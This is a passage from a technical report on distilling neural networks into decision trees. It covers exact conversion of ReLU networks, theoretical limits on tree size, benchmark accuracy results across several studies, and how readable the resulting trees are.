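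The guarantee covers only the error that comes from having too few samples, so the greedy tree may still be a poor copy of the teacher, particularly if it has to stay small. In their comparison with CART, Bastani and colleagues limited trees to 31 nodes. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the Gaussians describe. Port numbers and protocol flags do not follow a bell curve, so for network traffic many generated inputs could be ones that no real connection produces. TREPAN has the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues leave more expressive input distributions to future work.

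## Theory: when a network can be turned into a small tree

For many neural networks, one can build a decision tree that predicts the same class on every input, but that tree may be too large to read. Even when a small equivalent tree exists, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation.

### An exact tree for every ReLU network

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active and passes z on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. For a fixed set of active units, every logit is a weighted sum of the input features.

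A tree can determine which units are active by testing them one at a time. In the first hidden layer, each unit's z is a weighted sum of the features, so a node can test whether z exceeds zero. After those tests, the values entering the second layer are also known weighted sums of the features, so later nodes can test its units in the same way. The last nodes compare the logits to find the largest.

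*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a network that becomes a tree with three leaves. The network has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and one hidden unit, which outputs max(0, x₁). The logits of its three classes are 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's output. The root of the tree tests whether x₁ exceeds 0. If it doesn't, the logits are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the tree chooses class 1. If it does, a second node tests whether x₁ exceeds 0.001, and the tree chooses class 3 if so and class 1 otherwise.

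Chang and colleagues prove that this conversion works for every fully connected ReLU network that outputs its highest-scoring class. Each node of the resulting tree computes a sigmoid of a weighted sum, compares it with 0.5 and sends the input down one branch. This makes it a hard decision tree, although they call it soft because of the sigmoid. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for networks with a single output unit. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) covers networks that output numbers, which need trees with a linear formula at each leaf.

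Those formulas are necessary because a network's logits, and therefore its softmax probabilities, usually vary within a leaf's region. A finite hard tree with a fixed distribution at each leaf can therefore copy a network's classes exactly, but it generally can't copy its soft targets exactly.

### Counting the leaves

Take a network with 2 inputs and one hidden layer of 10 units. Each unit is active or inactive, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns, but most of them can never occur. Each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. To see why, add the lines one by one. The tenth line crosses the other nine at up to nine points, which cut it into ten pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. The general formula for N units and n inputs gives the same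 number:

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N units.

The saving disappears as the number of inputs grows. With 5 inputs, ten units allow up to 638 regions, and with 10 or more inputs all 1,024 patterns are possible. For a security classifier with 100 features and 64 hidden units, the limit is 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 18 billion billion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) exploits this growth and uses M units to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, which is possible because the leaves share parameters. However, that many leaves make the tree unwieldy when it is written out.

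Chang and colleagues keep their trees smaller by testing a unit only if some of the inputs that reach the node would make it active and others inactive. They check this with a linear program at every node. One of their networks, which drives a simulated car up a hill, has 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each and 3 possible actions. By their formula, its tree has at most 529 × 529 × 4 ≈ 1.1 million leaves, compared with 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. Every conversion they tried took less than a minute.

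The paper describes the tree's size as polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, which holds when the number of inputs and layers is fixed. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so it is 4 for the car but would be 1,568 for a network with two hidden layers that takes 784-pixel images of digits as input. In the paper's experiments, trees for a task with four inputs already grew faster than trees for the car.

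Chang and colleagues use the tree to prove that a controller reaches its goal, while the network stays in service. The tree is thus a surrogate with perfect fidelity, although it is read by a program rather than a person. The proofs ran up to 21 times faster than with the network for the car, and up to twice as fast for a pole-balancing task. They were still slow. Checking more than 64 time steps at once took over 60,000 seconds with the three-leaf tree, and checking more than 38 took that long with the network.

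Trees that only approximate a network can also be large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used CART to distill neural policies with 50 input features into hard trees that test one feature at each node. A tree limited to 15 levels had about 1,800 inner nodes, and one limited to 20 levels had about 4,200.

### How many answers a soft tree can give

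A soft decision tree that outputs the distribution at its most probable leaf has at most 2ᵈ possible outputs, where d is the number of levels of inner nodes, however well it is trained. Eight levels allow at most 256 outputs, which is plenty for classifying ten digits. A task with 1,000 classes needs at least ten levels, which provide 1,024 leaves, barely one per class.

The limit is tighter for soft targets. Suppose a teacher in a ten-class task gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of either 0.02 or 0.08, and every combination occurs. The teacher then produces 512 distributions, twice as many as a tree with 256 leaves can output.

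A decision tree approximates a smooth function with steps. If a probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 along a single direction, a tree with 256 leaves can match it to within 0.002. If the probability depends on eight features and the leaves form a regular grid, 256 leaves allow only two steps per feature.

Averaging all the leaves removes the limit, since path probabilities change continuously with the input. The average for each class still has to stay between the lowest and highest probabilities the leaves give it, so if no leaf gives a class more than 0.9, the tree can't either.

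### Why the type of test matters

Some simple functions have no small decision tree if each node may test only one feature. For example, Le and Weber (2026) prove in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that no such tree of polynomial size can determine whether a path of at most two links connects two given points in a graph, although an algorithm can do so quickly.

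A security version shows why. A laptop and a server have no direct link, but each of 20 other machines may be linked to the laptop, the server or both. The laptop can reach the server if at least one machine has both links. A ReLU network needs only 20 hidden units to check this, one per machine, each active only when both of that machine's links exist.

A tree that tests one link at a time needs more than a million leaves. In 2²⁰ configurations, every machine has exactly one of its two links. The server is unreachable in all of them, and the tests leading to a leaf must reveal a missing link at every machine to establish this. Those 20 missing links identify the configuration, so each of these configurations needs its own leaf. A tree with weighted-sum tests, by contrast, needs only 20 tests in a chain, each checking whether a machine's two links add up to more than 1.5.

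The exact conversion would not produce this short chain. It keeps testing the remaining units even after one active unit has determined the output, so its tree would also have over a million leaves. The size of a converted tree therefore doesn't indicate the size of the smallest equivalent tree.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how deep a tree must be to approximate a given classifier on any distribution of inputs. They allow any set of simple tests, where "simple" means a bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. They prove that only three outcomes are possible:

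- No tree built from these tests approximates the classifier to every desired accuracy on every distribution.
- Such trees exist, but the required accuracy alone sets no limit on their depth.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

If the tree's tests can use weighted sums, a ReLU classifier has the third outcome, because its exact tree has a finite, though possibly very large, depth. With single-feature tests, even a diagonal boundary leads to the second outcome. Suppose n pairs of points lie along the diagonal, with one point of each pair just above it and the other just below. Any rectangle containing two of the lower points also contains an upper one. Since each leaf covers a rectangle, a tree that classifies them all correctly needs at least n leaves, and n has no upper limit.

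A gap between the classes can help keep the tree small. Bressan and colleagues give the example of separating a ball from its surroundings. A tree with weighted-sum tests can do this at a fixed depth if no data fall in a thin shell around the ball. Without that gap, they expect the tree to grow as the data get closer to the ball's surface. This is awkward for security classifiers, because an attacker looking for misclassified inputs may well produce many close to the boundary.

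### Finding a small tree inside the network

Even if a small equivalent tree exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives this task a precise definition, called PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives a teacher f, including its weights, and sample inputs from an unknown distribution D. It must return a student g for which

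Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D,

and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is and whichever teacher it receives from a given class. In other words, the student must have a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. In ordinary PAC learning, the algorithm sees only labelled examples.

If a network's answer depends on only k of its d binary features, an algorithm can identify them with relatively few queries to the network. Learning the same function from noisy examples probably takes on the order of dᵏ steps, or 10 billion for 5 features out of 100. In general, however, finding a small decision tree remains NP-hard with queries alone, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues instead grow trees greedily, which does not guarantee that they find the small tree.

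Boix-Adserà's algorithm also reads the network's activations. It assumes that the network computes a small decision tree over binary features, and that its activations linearly encode every intermediate step. A step is a path from the root to any node, such as "the message has an attachment and the sender is unknown". If φ(x) lists the activations for input x, then each path S must have a weight vector w with

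w·φ(x) = 1 if x passes every test on S, and 0 otherwise,

and the length of w must not exceed a limit τ.

The algorithm starts with the empty path and extends it by every possible test. For each extended path, it fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether an input satisfies the path. It discards paths that no probe with small weights can predict, then extends the others by another test. Once the paths are deep enough, it uses sample inputs to estimate which class the teacher gives on each remaining path. Dynamic programming then assembles the paths into the tree with the highest estimated fidelity.

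The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can encode only a limited number of paths with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2³ᵏ⁺⁴τ²B² paths with k tests can pass, where B is the largest length of φ(x). The running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree, but for arbitrary input distributions it also grows as a power of 2ʳ, where r is the tree's depth. It is therefore polynomial overall only if the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the tree's size. This restriction does not apply to uniformly distributed inputs.

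A network's activations show steps that may not be apparent from its final answers. For example, when a label depends on whether exactly one of two switches is on, testing either switch alone doesn't improve a greedy learner's predictions. A probe of the activations can still detect that the network encodes the path "first switch on, second switch off".

### Do trained networks meet the assumption?

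Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 binary features, using five networks for each tree depth. The implementation kept a fixed number of the best-predicted paths at each level.

| Tree depth | Paths kept per level | Agreement with the original tree | Share of possible paths probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.15% |
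| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

At depth 5 there are about 2.5 billion possible paths, so random probing would almost never have found the right ones. The activations therefore contained usable information about the trees. But these networks were trained on labels generated by small trees, and Boix-Adserà leaves tests beyond synthetic settings to future work. Many studies have found that networks encode meaningful features linearly, but the theorem requires more than that. For example, a malware detector may encode "the file is packed" linearly and still compute a function that no small tree matches.

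If trees in the allowed class can match the teacher to any accuracy, and the set of possible inputs is countable, log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough, regardless of how complicated the models are. For 99% fidelity (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 300 samples, although the result doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. When no tree of the allowed size matches the teacher, the aim is to find the best available one, and the guarantees are weaker. Boix-Adserà constructs cases in which the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

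Another option is a different kind of student. Le and Weber extend Boix-Adserà's method to graph neural networks that apply a small tree repeatedly at each point of a graph. Such a student can represent their two-link problem compactly. The proven running time still grows exponentially with the number of points, so they claim efficiency only for graphs of a fixed size.

### What more samples can guarantee

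The convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues applies to any teacher that answers queries, but its guarantee is weaker. Let T* be the ideal greedy tree that the extracted tree approaches as the number of samples increases. For any positive ε and δ, given enough samples per node, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If T* agrees with the teacher on only 80% of inputs, more samples bring the extracted tree's fidelity closer to 80%, not 100%. Bressan and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't bound the depth needed, which the user has to choose. In one test by Bastani and colleagues, 31-node trees extracted from wine-classifying neural networks had an F1 score of 0.913 against the networks' predictions.

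When the switches in the two-switch problem are independent and equally likely to be on or off, T* agrees with the teacher only half the time, although a tree with three tests would always agree. No single split reduces the impurity, and the procedure stops when the best gain is zero, so it returns a single leaf. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one by requiring a unique best split at every node. A third feature with a slight gain could break the tie, but the procedure would then split on that feature first.

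Convergence should at least make the tree more stable, and *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* tested this on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. It extracted ten trees and counted how often corresponding nodes used the same feature and threshold. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node, and only 67% matched with 20,000.

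## Benchmark experiments: what accuracy is gained and lost

A distilled tree is usually more accurate than one trained only on the true labels, and less accurate than its teacher. One way to express its position between the two is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

share of gap closed = (D − L) / (T − L),

where D is the accuracy of the distilled tree, L that of the same kind of tree trained on labels, and T that of the teacher. It also helps to compare errors, since a student with 97% accuracy makes three times as many mistakes as a teacher with 99%.

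*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* distilled one neural network into another on MNIST. Distillation closed 91% of the gap in errors between the student trained without it and the teacher, and the distilled student made 1.1 times as many errors as the teacher. No tree tested below comes close to that on MNIST.

### Frosst and Hinton's three datasets

Frosst and Hinton tested soft trees on MNIST, Connect4 (positions from the board game, labelled with the game's outcome) and Letter (numerical descriptions of capital letters). The trees were meant to replace the neural networks that served as their teachers.

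| Dataset | Classes | Tree depth | Trained on labels | Distilled | Teacher | Gap closed | Student errors per teacher error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Connect4 | 3 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | – | – |
| Letter | 26 | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% | 4.6 |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, distillation cut the tree's errors from 555 to 324, while the teacher, a convolutional network, made 79. On Letter, the teacher was an ensemble of networks, and the distilled tree still misclassified almost one letter in five. On Connect4, even without a teacher, the soft tree was more accurate than other researchers' trees trained by gradient descent, which had reached 76.50% at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20.

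The paper reports a single accuracy for each tree and doesn't report repeated runs, a measure of spread or fidelity. The gain on MNIST is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test images, which would account for only a few tenths of a point. But it could depend partly on the random starting weights, or on how hard Frosst and Hinton searched for good settings. They describe 94.45% as the highest accuracy they achieved by training on labels, but don't say how many times they trained either tree. They also report no experiment with the extra unlabelled data they recommend.

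Independent implementations support the 94.45% reported for a tree trained on labels better than they support the gain from distillation. xuyxu reached 94.15% at depth 5 and 94.38% at depth 7, though these figures are slightly optimistic because xuyxu measured test accuracy after every pass through the training data and reported the best value. In *distill nn tree*, a convolutional network scored 99.29%, but a tree of depth 4 trained on labels scored only 80.88%. That tree has only 16 leaves for ten digits, but one more level probably doesn't account for the whole 13-point difference from xuyxu's smaller tree. Poor tuning may explain much of it, since nobody searched the settings exhaustively, according to the README. None of these results tests the 96.76% reported for a distilled tree of depth 8.

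### Hard trees on MNIST and Connect-4

Three later studies distilled neural networks into hard trees on the same data. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) fitted CART regression trees to the teacher's logits and chose the class with the highest predicted logit. Its aim was to explain the network, but it measured accuracy, not fidelity. Li and colleagues trained their rectified trees on mixtures of labels and teacher probabilities. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) compared CART with several kinds of distillation at depths from 4 to 12, averaging ten runs. Biehler and colleagues, at the French banking group BPCE, wanted trees that could operate without the teacher.

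| Dataset | Study and tree | Trained on labels | Distilled | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Liu and colleagues, depth 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 99.25% | 6% |
| MNIST | Biehler and colleagues, depth 8 | 79.67% | 79.82% | 97.13% | 1% |
| MNIST | Li and colleagues, no depth limit | 87.55% | 88.57% | 99.42% | 9% |
| Connect-4 | Liu and colleagues, depth 8 | 67.50% | 70.70% | 86.62% | 17% |
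| Connect-4 | Biehler and colleagues, depth 8, teacher's probabilities only | 70.21% | 70.06% | 81.50% | −1% |
| Connect-4 | Biehler and colleagues, depth 8, probabilities mixed with labels | 70.21% | 72.59% | 81.50% | 21% |

On MNIST, the type of tree affects accuracy much more than the teacher does. Even without distillation, Frosst and Hinton's soft tree beat every distilled hard tree in the table. Each of its filters applies weights to all 784 pixels, whereas a hard tree of depth 8 tests at most eight pixels of any image. A better teacher doesn't remove that limit. Li and colleagues distilled three networks with accuracies from 98.33% to 99.49%, and the resulting trees all scored between 88.2% and 88.6%.

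The results for Connect-4 are less consistent. The best label-trained tree of Liu and colleagues scored 69.19% at depth 7 but 67.50% at depth 8, so part of their 3.2-point gain at depth 8 comes from a dip in the baseline. Biehler and colleagues also fitted CART to logits, using a teacher with the same hidden layer sizes. Over ten runs at depth 8, the distilled tree averaged 70.23% and the label-trained tree 70.21%. At depths 4 to 6, distillation lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

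Trees trained on the teacher's probabilities alone also did worse than CART at depths 4, 5, 6 and 8. Mixing the probabilities with the true labels raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3 points at every depth. Biehler and colleagues suggest that the labels may correct the teacher's mistakes. But when they corrected those mistakes directly, by swapping two probabilities wherever the teacher chose the wrong class, the tree reached only 70.85% at depth 8, so correcting mistakes explains at most part of the benefit.

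How much of the accuracy gap between tree and network was closed by distillation in Frosst and Hinton's Connect4 experiment depends on their network's accuracy, which is missing from their result. The share was 69% if their network was as accurate as the one used by Biehler and colleagues, and 25% if it matched the more accurate network of Liu and colleagues.

### Tables of measurements and records

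Many practical classifiers work on tables whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as a customer's age or income. Li and colleagues tested rectified trees on ten public datasets, mostly of this kind, using random forests and boosted trees as teachers rather than neural networks. The results for six of the datasets, with a random forest as teacher, show how much the benefit varies.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary tree | Distilled tree | Forest | Nodes, ordinary → distilled |
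|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 81.86% | 86.18% | 86.54% | 7,869 → 2,286 |
| Bank | 2 | 87.60% | 90.11% | 90.38% | 4,302 → 1,678 |
| EEG | 2 | 82.88% | 83.02% | 81.50% | 1,858 → 1,948 |
| Connect-4 | 3 | 71.73% | 76.69% | 75.38% | 18,152 → 8,813 |
| Letter | 26 | 85.65% | 86.01% | 91.56% | 2,752 → 2,464 |
| Isolet | 26 | 79.83% | 81.40% | 93.68% | 707 → 464 |

Distillation closed about 90% of the gap on Adult (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000) and on Bank. Li and colleagues did not prune any of their trees, though. An ordinary tree with 7,869 nodes has probably overfitted, and pruning it might have produced some of the same gain without a teacher. Biehler and colleagues limited the depth of their baseline tree on Adult and required at least 40 examples per leaf. Soft targets from a neural network still raised the F1 score by 1.3 to 3.3 points, so distillation did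 more than make up for a lack of pruning.

EEG has only two classes, like Adult, but distillation barely improved accuracy on it. The forest was less accurate than the ordinary tree, so the distilled tree had little to learn from it. Boosted trees were a much better teacher, with 90.58% accuracy, but the distilled tree still reached only 83.01%.

Li and colleagues also chose the weight on the true labels in a way that favours their method. Their search included a weight of 1, which gives an ordinary CART tree, and the paper describes no separate validation data for the search. The distilled tree was therefore very unlikely to score below CART. This choice alone is unlikely to explain the large gains on Adult and Bank, but it might explain the gains of a few tenths on Letter and EEG.

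On Connect-4, the tree was more accurate than the forest it was trained to imitate. The extra accuracy helps if the tree will replace the forest, but it also means the tree disagrees with the forest on at least 1.3% of positions, which makes it a less faithful surrogate. The paper doesn't report the actual fidelity.

Biehler and colleagues found their largest gain in card-fraud detection. The data covered about a million online payments to one French transport retailer, 0.07% of them fraudulent. They trained on three months of payments, used the next month for validation and tested on the last. Their score combined precision with the share of fraudulent money caught. A neural network scored 0.412 and ordinary trees between 0.250 and 0.301, depending on depth. Trees trained on the network's probabilities scored between 0.404 and 0.408 at every depth from 4 to 10.

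Much of that improvement did not require a teacher. Adding artificial fraud cases to the training data, a standard remedy for rare classes, raised the depth-4 tree's score to 0.398. At depth 10, the same method scored only 0.263, compared with 0.408 for the distilled tree. With so few real fraud cases, an ordinary deep tree can easily build leaves around individual payments, which the teacher's probabilities seem to have prevented.

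Newer comparisons use much stronger teachers. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) distilled TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables that takes a labelled training set as part of its input and classifies new rows without further training. The paper compared methods on 64 datasets, using hard trees of depth 5 and training sets capped at 100 to 1,000 examples.

With up to 200 training examples, distillation lowered CART's mean AUC by about 0.01 in three of four groups of datasets and raised it by 0.001 in the fourth. With up to 1,000 examples, CART trees distilled from TabPFN had the best average rank of all the methods tested. TabPFN learns from the same examples as the tree, so a larger training set can also improve the labels it supplies.

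The results also depended on the learning algorithm. GradTree, a hard tree that Marton and colleagues train by gradient descent, gained 0.020 to 0.028 AUC from the same teacher in three groups and lost 0.008 in the fourth, again with up to 200 examples. Wang and Johansson's own method, a network that generates a tree directly from a training set, ranked first with up to 100 examples when tuned to each dataset.

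Ensembles of trees can keep nearly all of a tabular foundation model's performance. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), boosted-tree students built with the LightGBM library retained 98.8–99.6% of the teacher's AUC on 16 two-class datasets and beat LightGBM trained in the default way. Small neural students retained about 90% and did worse than their own default baselines. These percentages overstate how well every student did, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would "retain" 59% of a teacher's AUC of 0.85. Each boosted student is also a collection of trees, which is much harder to read than a single tree.

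### Depth and the number of classes

Distilled trees lose accuracy mostly because they are kept small. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converted networks exactly, with no loss of accuracy, but the trees were large. Networks with only 12 hidden units became trees with 114 nodes for the three iris species and 398 for a dataset of car evaluations. A network with 96 hidden units that predicts forest cover with 88% accuracy became a tree with 7,638,684 nodes.

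For trees small enough that people might read them, adding a level can improve accuracy more than distillation does. In MNIST tests by Liu and colleagues, a distilled tree of depth 8 scored 81.25%, while an ordinary tree of depth 9 scored 83.04%. Without a depth limit, distillation raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.28%.

On Connect-4, by contrast, Biehler and colleagues' distilled tree of depth 6, trained on mixed labels, averaged 71.55% accuracy, slightly more than an ordinary tree of depth 12. The distilled tree has at most 64 leaves, while the ordinary one can have up to 4,096. For a bank that has to explain each decision, shorter paths may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

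Distillation is harder with many classes, because a small tree then has few leaves for the variety within each class. On the datasets with nine or more classes, distilling from Li and colleagues' forest teachers closed only 6–15% of the gap. On five of the seven datasets with two or three classes, it closed at least 60%, and on a sixth, Connect-4, the tree overtook its teacher. The exception was EEG, so having few classes does not guarantee a benefit. Trees can still be accurate on tasks with many classes, even where distillation adds little. On Letter, Li and colleagues' ordinary hard tree scored 85.65%, more than the 81.0% of Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree.

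The hard tree was larger, with 2,752 nodes against 1,023, and the two studies may have divided the data differently. Even so, the result is the reverse of the one on MNIST, where soft trees were far ahead. Letter consists of a few summary measurements of each character, and a threshold on one of them can be informative, whereas a single pixel gives very little information about which digit an image shows. Soft trees also have advantages beyond weighted sums. In work by Moayyedi and Yang, a soft tree trained without a teacher came close to a neural network and clearly beat a hard tree that also used weighted-sum tests.

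### Extra inputs labelled by the teacher

Biehler and colleagues tested the use of unlabelled data on the regression task of predicting how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices under different settings. They kept the true running times for 3,866 training examples and trained a neural network on them. The network then labelled 11,838 more examples for training a hard tree.

| Tree depth | Error of ordinary tree | Error with added examples |
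|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.63 | 49.77 |
| 5 | 28.70 | 29.10 |
| 6 | 23.03 | 17.42 |
| 7 | 22.88 | 10.13 |
| 8 | 22.87 | 7.14 |
| 10 | 22.87 | 7.04 |

The errors are mean squared errors, in hundredths. A shallow tree gained nothing, because it already had enough examples to choose its few splits. The added examples helped greatly from depth 6 and reduced the error by more than two thirds at depth 8.

Part of this improvement comes from the rule that each leaf must hold at least 40 examples. With 3,866 examples, a tree can have at most 96 leaves, so it soon stops growing even if it is allowed more depth. With the additional examples, the limit rises to 392. A lower minimum might also have improved the ordinary tree, at the risk of overfitting.

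Adding more teacher-labelled data did not always reduce the error. In a preliminary test at depth 7, the error fell from 24.73 with no added data to 10.26 with 5% of the unlabelled pool, then rose to 11.40 with 10%. As the share of teacher labels grows, the tree may learn more of the teacher's mistakes, although random variation could also explain such a small rise.

The extra inputs should also resemble the cases the tree will be used on. Biehler and colleagues tried to predict what share of a loan a bank loses when a customer defaults. True values existed only for customers who had defaulted, so a network estimated the values for solvent ones. At depth 7, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose from 27.55% to 34.66%, but the share within 0.2 fell from 93.56% to 89.20%. The mean squared error barely changed. The bank would have to decide whether the gain in close estimates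 justifies the increase in large errors.

### Keeping the network and changing its last layer

Neural-backed decision trees avoid most of the loss on images by leaving the network in place. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replace only its final linear layer, which normally turns the network's learned features into logits. The method has four steps:

1. Take the weight vector for each class from the trained network's final layer and make it a leaf.
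2. Repeatedly group the most similar vectors, and give each inner node the average of the vectors below it.
3. At each node, compare the image's features with the children's vectors and use a softmax to turn the results into branch probabilities.
4. Choose the class whose leaf has the highest path probability.

Wan and colleagues then trained the network further, with an additional loss on the path probabilities. The targets are the true labels, so this is not distillation. They tested the method on photographs, including ImageNet and two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

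| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Neural-backed tree | Ordinary tree on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 52.09% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | not reported |

Even an ordinary tree lost only one point of accuracy with ten classes when it used the network's features, far less than hard trees lose on MNIST pixels. It lost about 12 points with 100 or 200 classes. Grouping classes by their weight vectors was not enough to prevent such drops, since the neural-backed tree scored 61.93% on CIFAR-100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet without the additional training loss.

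The neural-backed tree was more accurate than the original network on CIFAR-100, but an equally trained network with its usual final layer may be just as accurate. When Wan and colleagues ran the network with that layer after the tree's extra training, its accuracy rose by up to 2 points. The tree structure did help with unfamiliar classes. When a photograph showed an animal absent from the training data, the tree assigned it to the right broad group at least 8 points more often than the original network did.

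In return, the tree's nodes no longer test the input directly. A node may separate animals from vehicles by using a weighted sum of the network's learned features. Wan and colleagues name the nodes afterwards using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general, but these names don't affect the classification. The layers that turn pixels into features are as hard to interpret as before, and the whole network still has to run for every image.

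## Evidence on transparency: what a person can read from the tree

Distillation sacrifices some of a network's accuracy to produce decisions that people can follow. Whether people can follow a tree's decisions depends partly on how much they have to read.

### The size of an explanation

A soft tree with eight levels of inner nodes, trained on 784-pixel images, has 255 filters and about 203,000 parameters. If the tree answers from its most probable leaf, a person can follow one decision by reading only the eight filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each. Those filters still hold 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights. A hard tree of the same depth uses at most eight tests per decision, each with one pixel and one threshold, so its explanation fits in 16 numbers.

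*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Eight threshold tests are within that range, and eight filters are too, but only if a reader can take in each filter as a single item. Checking a whole tree takes more work than checking one decision, because a hard tree of depth 8 can contain 255 different tests. Liu and colleagues stopped at ten levels because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to comprehend, though they did not test this on readers.

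Averaging all the leaves is slightly more accurate, since less probable leaves can together outweigh the most probable one, but the explanation must then include all 255 filters (199,920 weights) instead of the 8 on a single path. Each extra level adds one filter to a path but roughly doubles the number in the tree.

Even with the single-leaf rule, one path may not fully explain the answer. If the leaf's path probability exceeds 0.5, no other leaf can have a higher one, so the eight filters on the path are enough to explain the choice. Exceeding 0.5 over eight levels takes an average branch probability of about 0.92. Below 0.5, a reader also has to rule out the other leaves, which requires filters from elsewhere in the tree.

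### Reading filters as pictures

When the inputs are images, a filter has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. Frosst and Hinton did this for a soft tree of depth 4 trained on MNIST. At the rightmost inner node, the only likely digits left are 3 and 8. The filter there responds to ink in the two areas where strokes would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8.

To understand a filter this way, a reader needs to know what the nodes above it do. A 0 also has ink on its left side, so the same filter might treat it like an 8, but the earlier filters send most 0s elsewhere. Reading a filter in this context is still easier than interpreting a hidden unit. Some of the picture is also noise, because the corners of MNIST images are almost always blank and training barely changes the weights there.

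Connect4 positions also form a picture, because each feature describes a square on the board. Frosst and Hinton found that the first filter in the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They concluded that the two kinds of game develop differently enough to justify a split at the root.

Both interpretations are plausible, but Frosst and Hinton did not test them on new inputs. Wan and colleagues describe a way to do this for neural-backed trees, in which a decision tree replaces only the network's last layer. They guess what a node separates, collect pictures of classes absent from the training data, and count how many go to the expected side. A node that seemed to separate animals from vehicles sent 80–95% of unfamiliar animals and vehicles to the expected side. But a tree trained on the same ten classes grouped 88% of seashore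 photographs with vehicles that have a blue background, so it was also relying on the surroundings. One could test the MNIST filter by adding the missing strokes to 3s and checking whether they change sides.

### Features without a layout

Features from network traffic and program files rarely form a picture. With 100 features, a path of eight filters would have 800 weights, and plotting each filter as a square would create patterns that depend only on the order of the features. Frosst and Hinton say they focused on spatial data "for the sake of visualization". They also trained a tree on the Letter dataset, whose features are numerical measurements, but show none of its filters.

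The weights can also mislead, because their sizes depend on the features' units. Suppose a filter gives bytes sent a weight of 0.001 and duration in seconds a weight of 2. If byte counts typically vary by 10,000 and durations by one second, bytes change the weighted sum by 10 and duration by only 2, even though duration has the much larger weight. Rescaling the features before training solves this problem, but weights can still mislead when features rise and fall together, as packets and bytes do. If two rescaled features are nearly identical, weights of +5 and −4 have almost the same effect as +1 and 0, so a reader would mistake one weak influence for two strong, opposing ones.

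One remedy is to reduce each filter to a single feature. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees to control simulated systems by trial and error, without a teacher. After training, they kept only the feature with the largest weight at each node, adjusted the threshold and gave each leaf one action. For comparison, they trained neural networks on the same tasks and fitted ordinary hard trees to the actions of the best-performing model. Higher scores are better.

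| Task | Network | Soft tree | Soft tree reduced to a hard tree | Hard tree fitted to the best model's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

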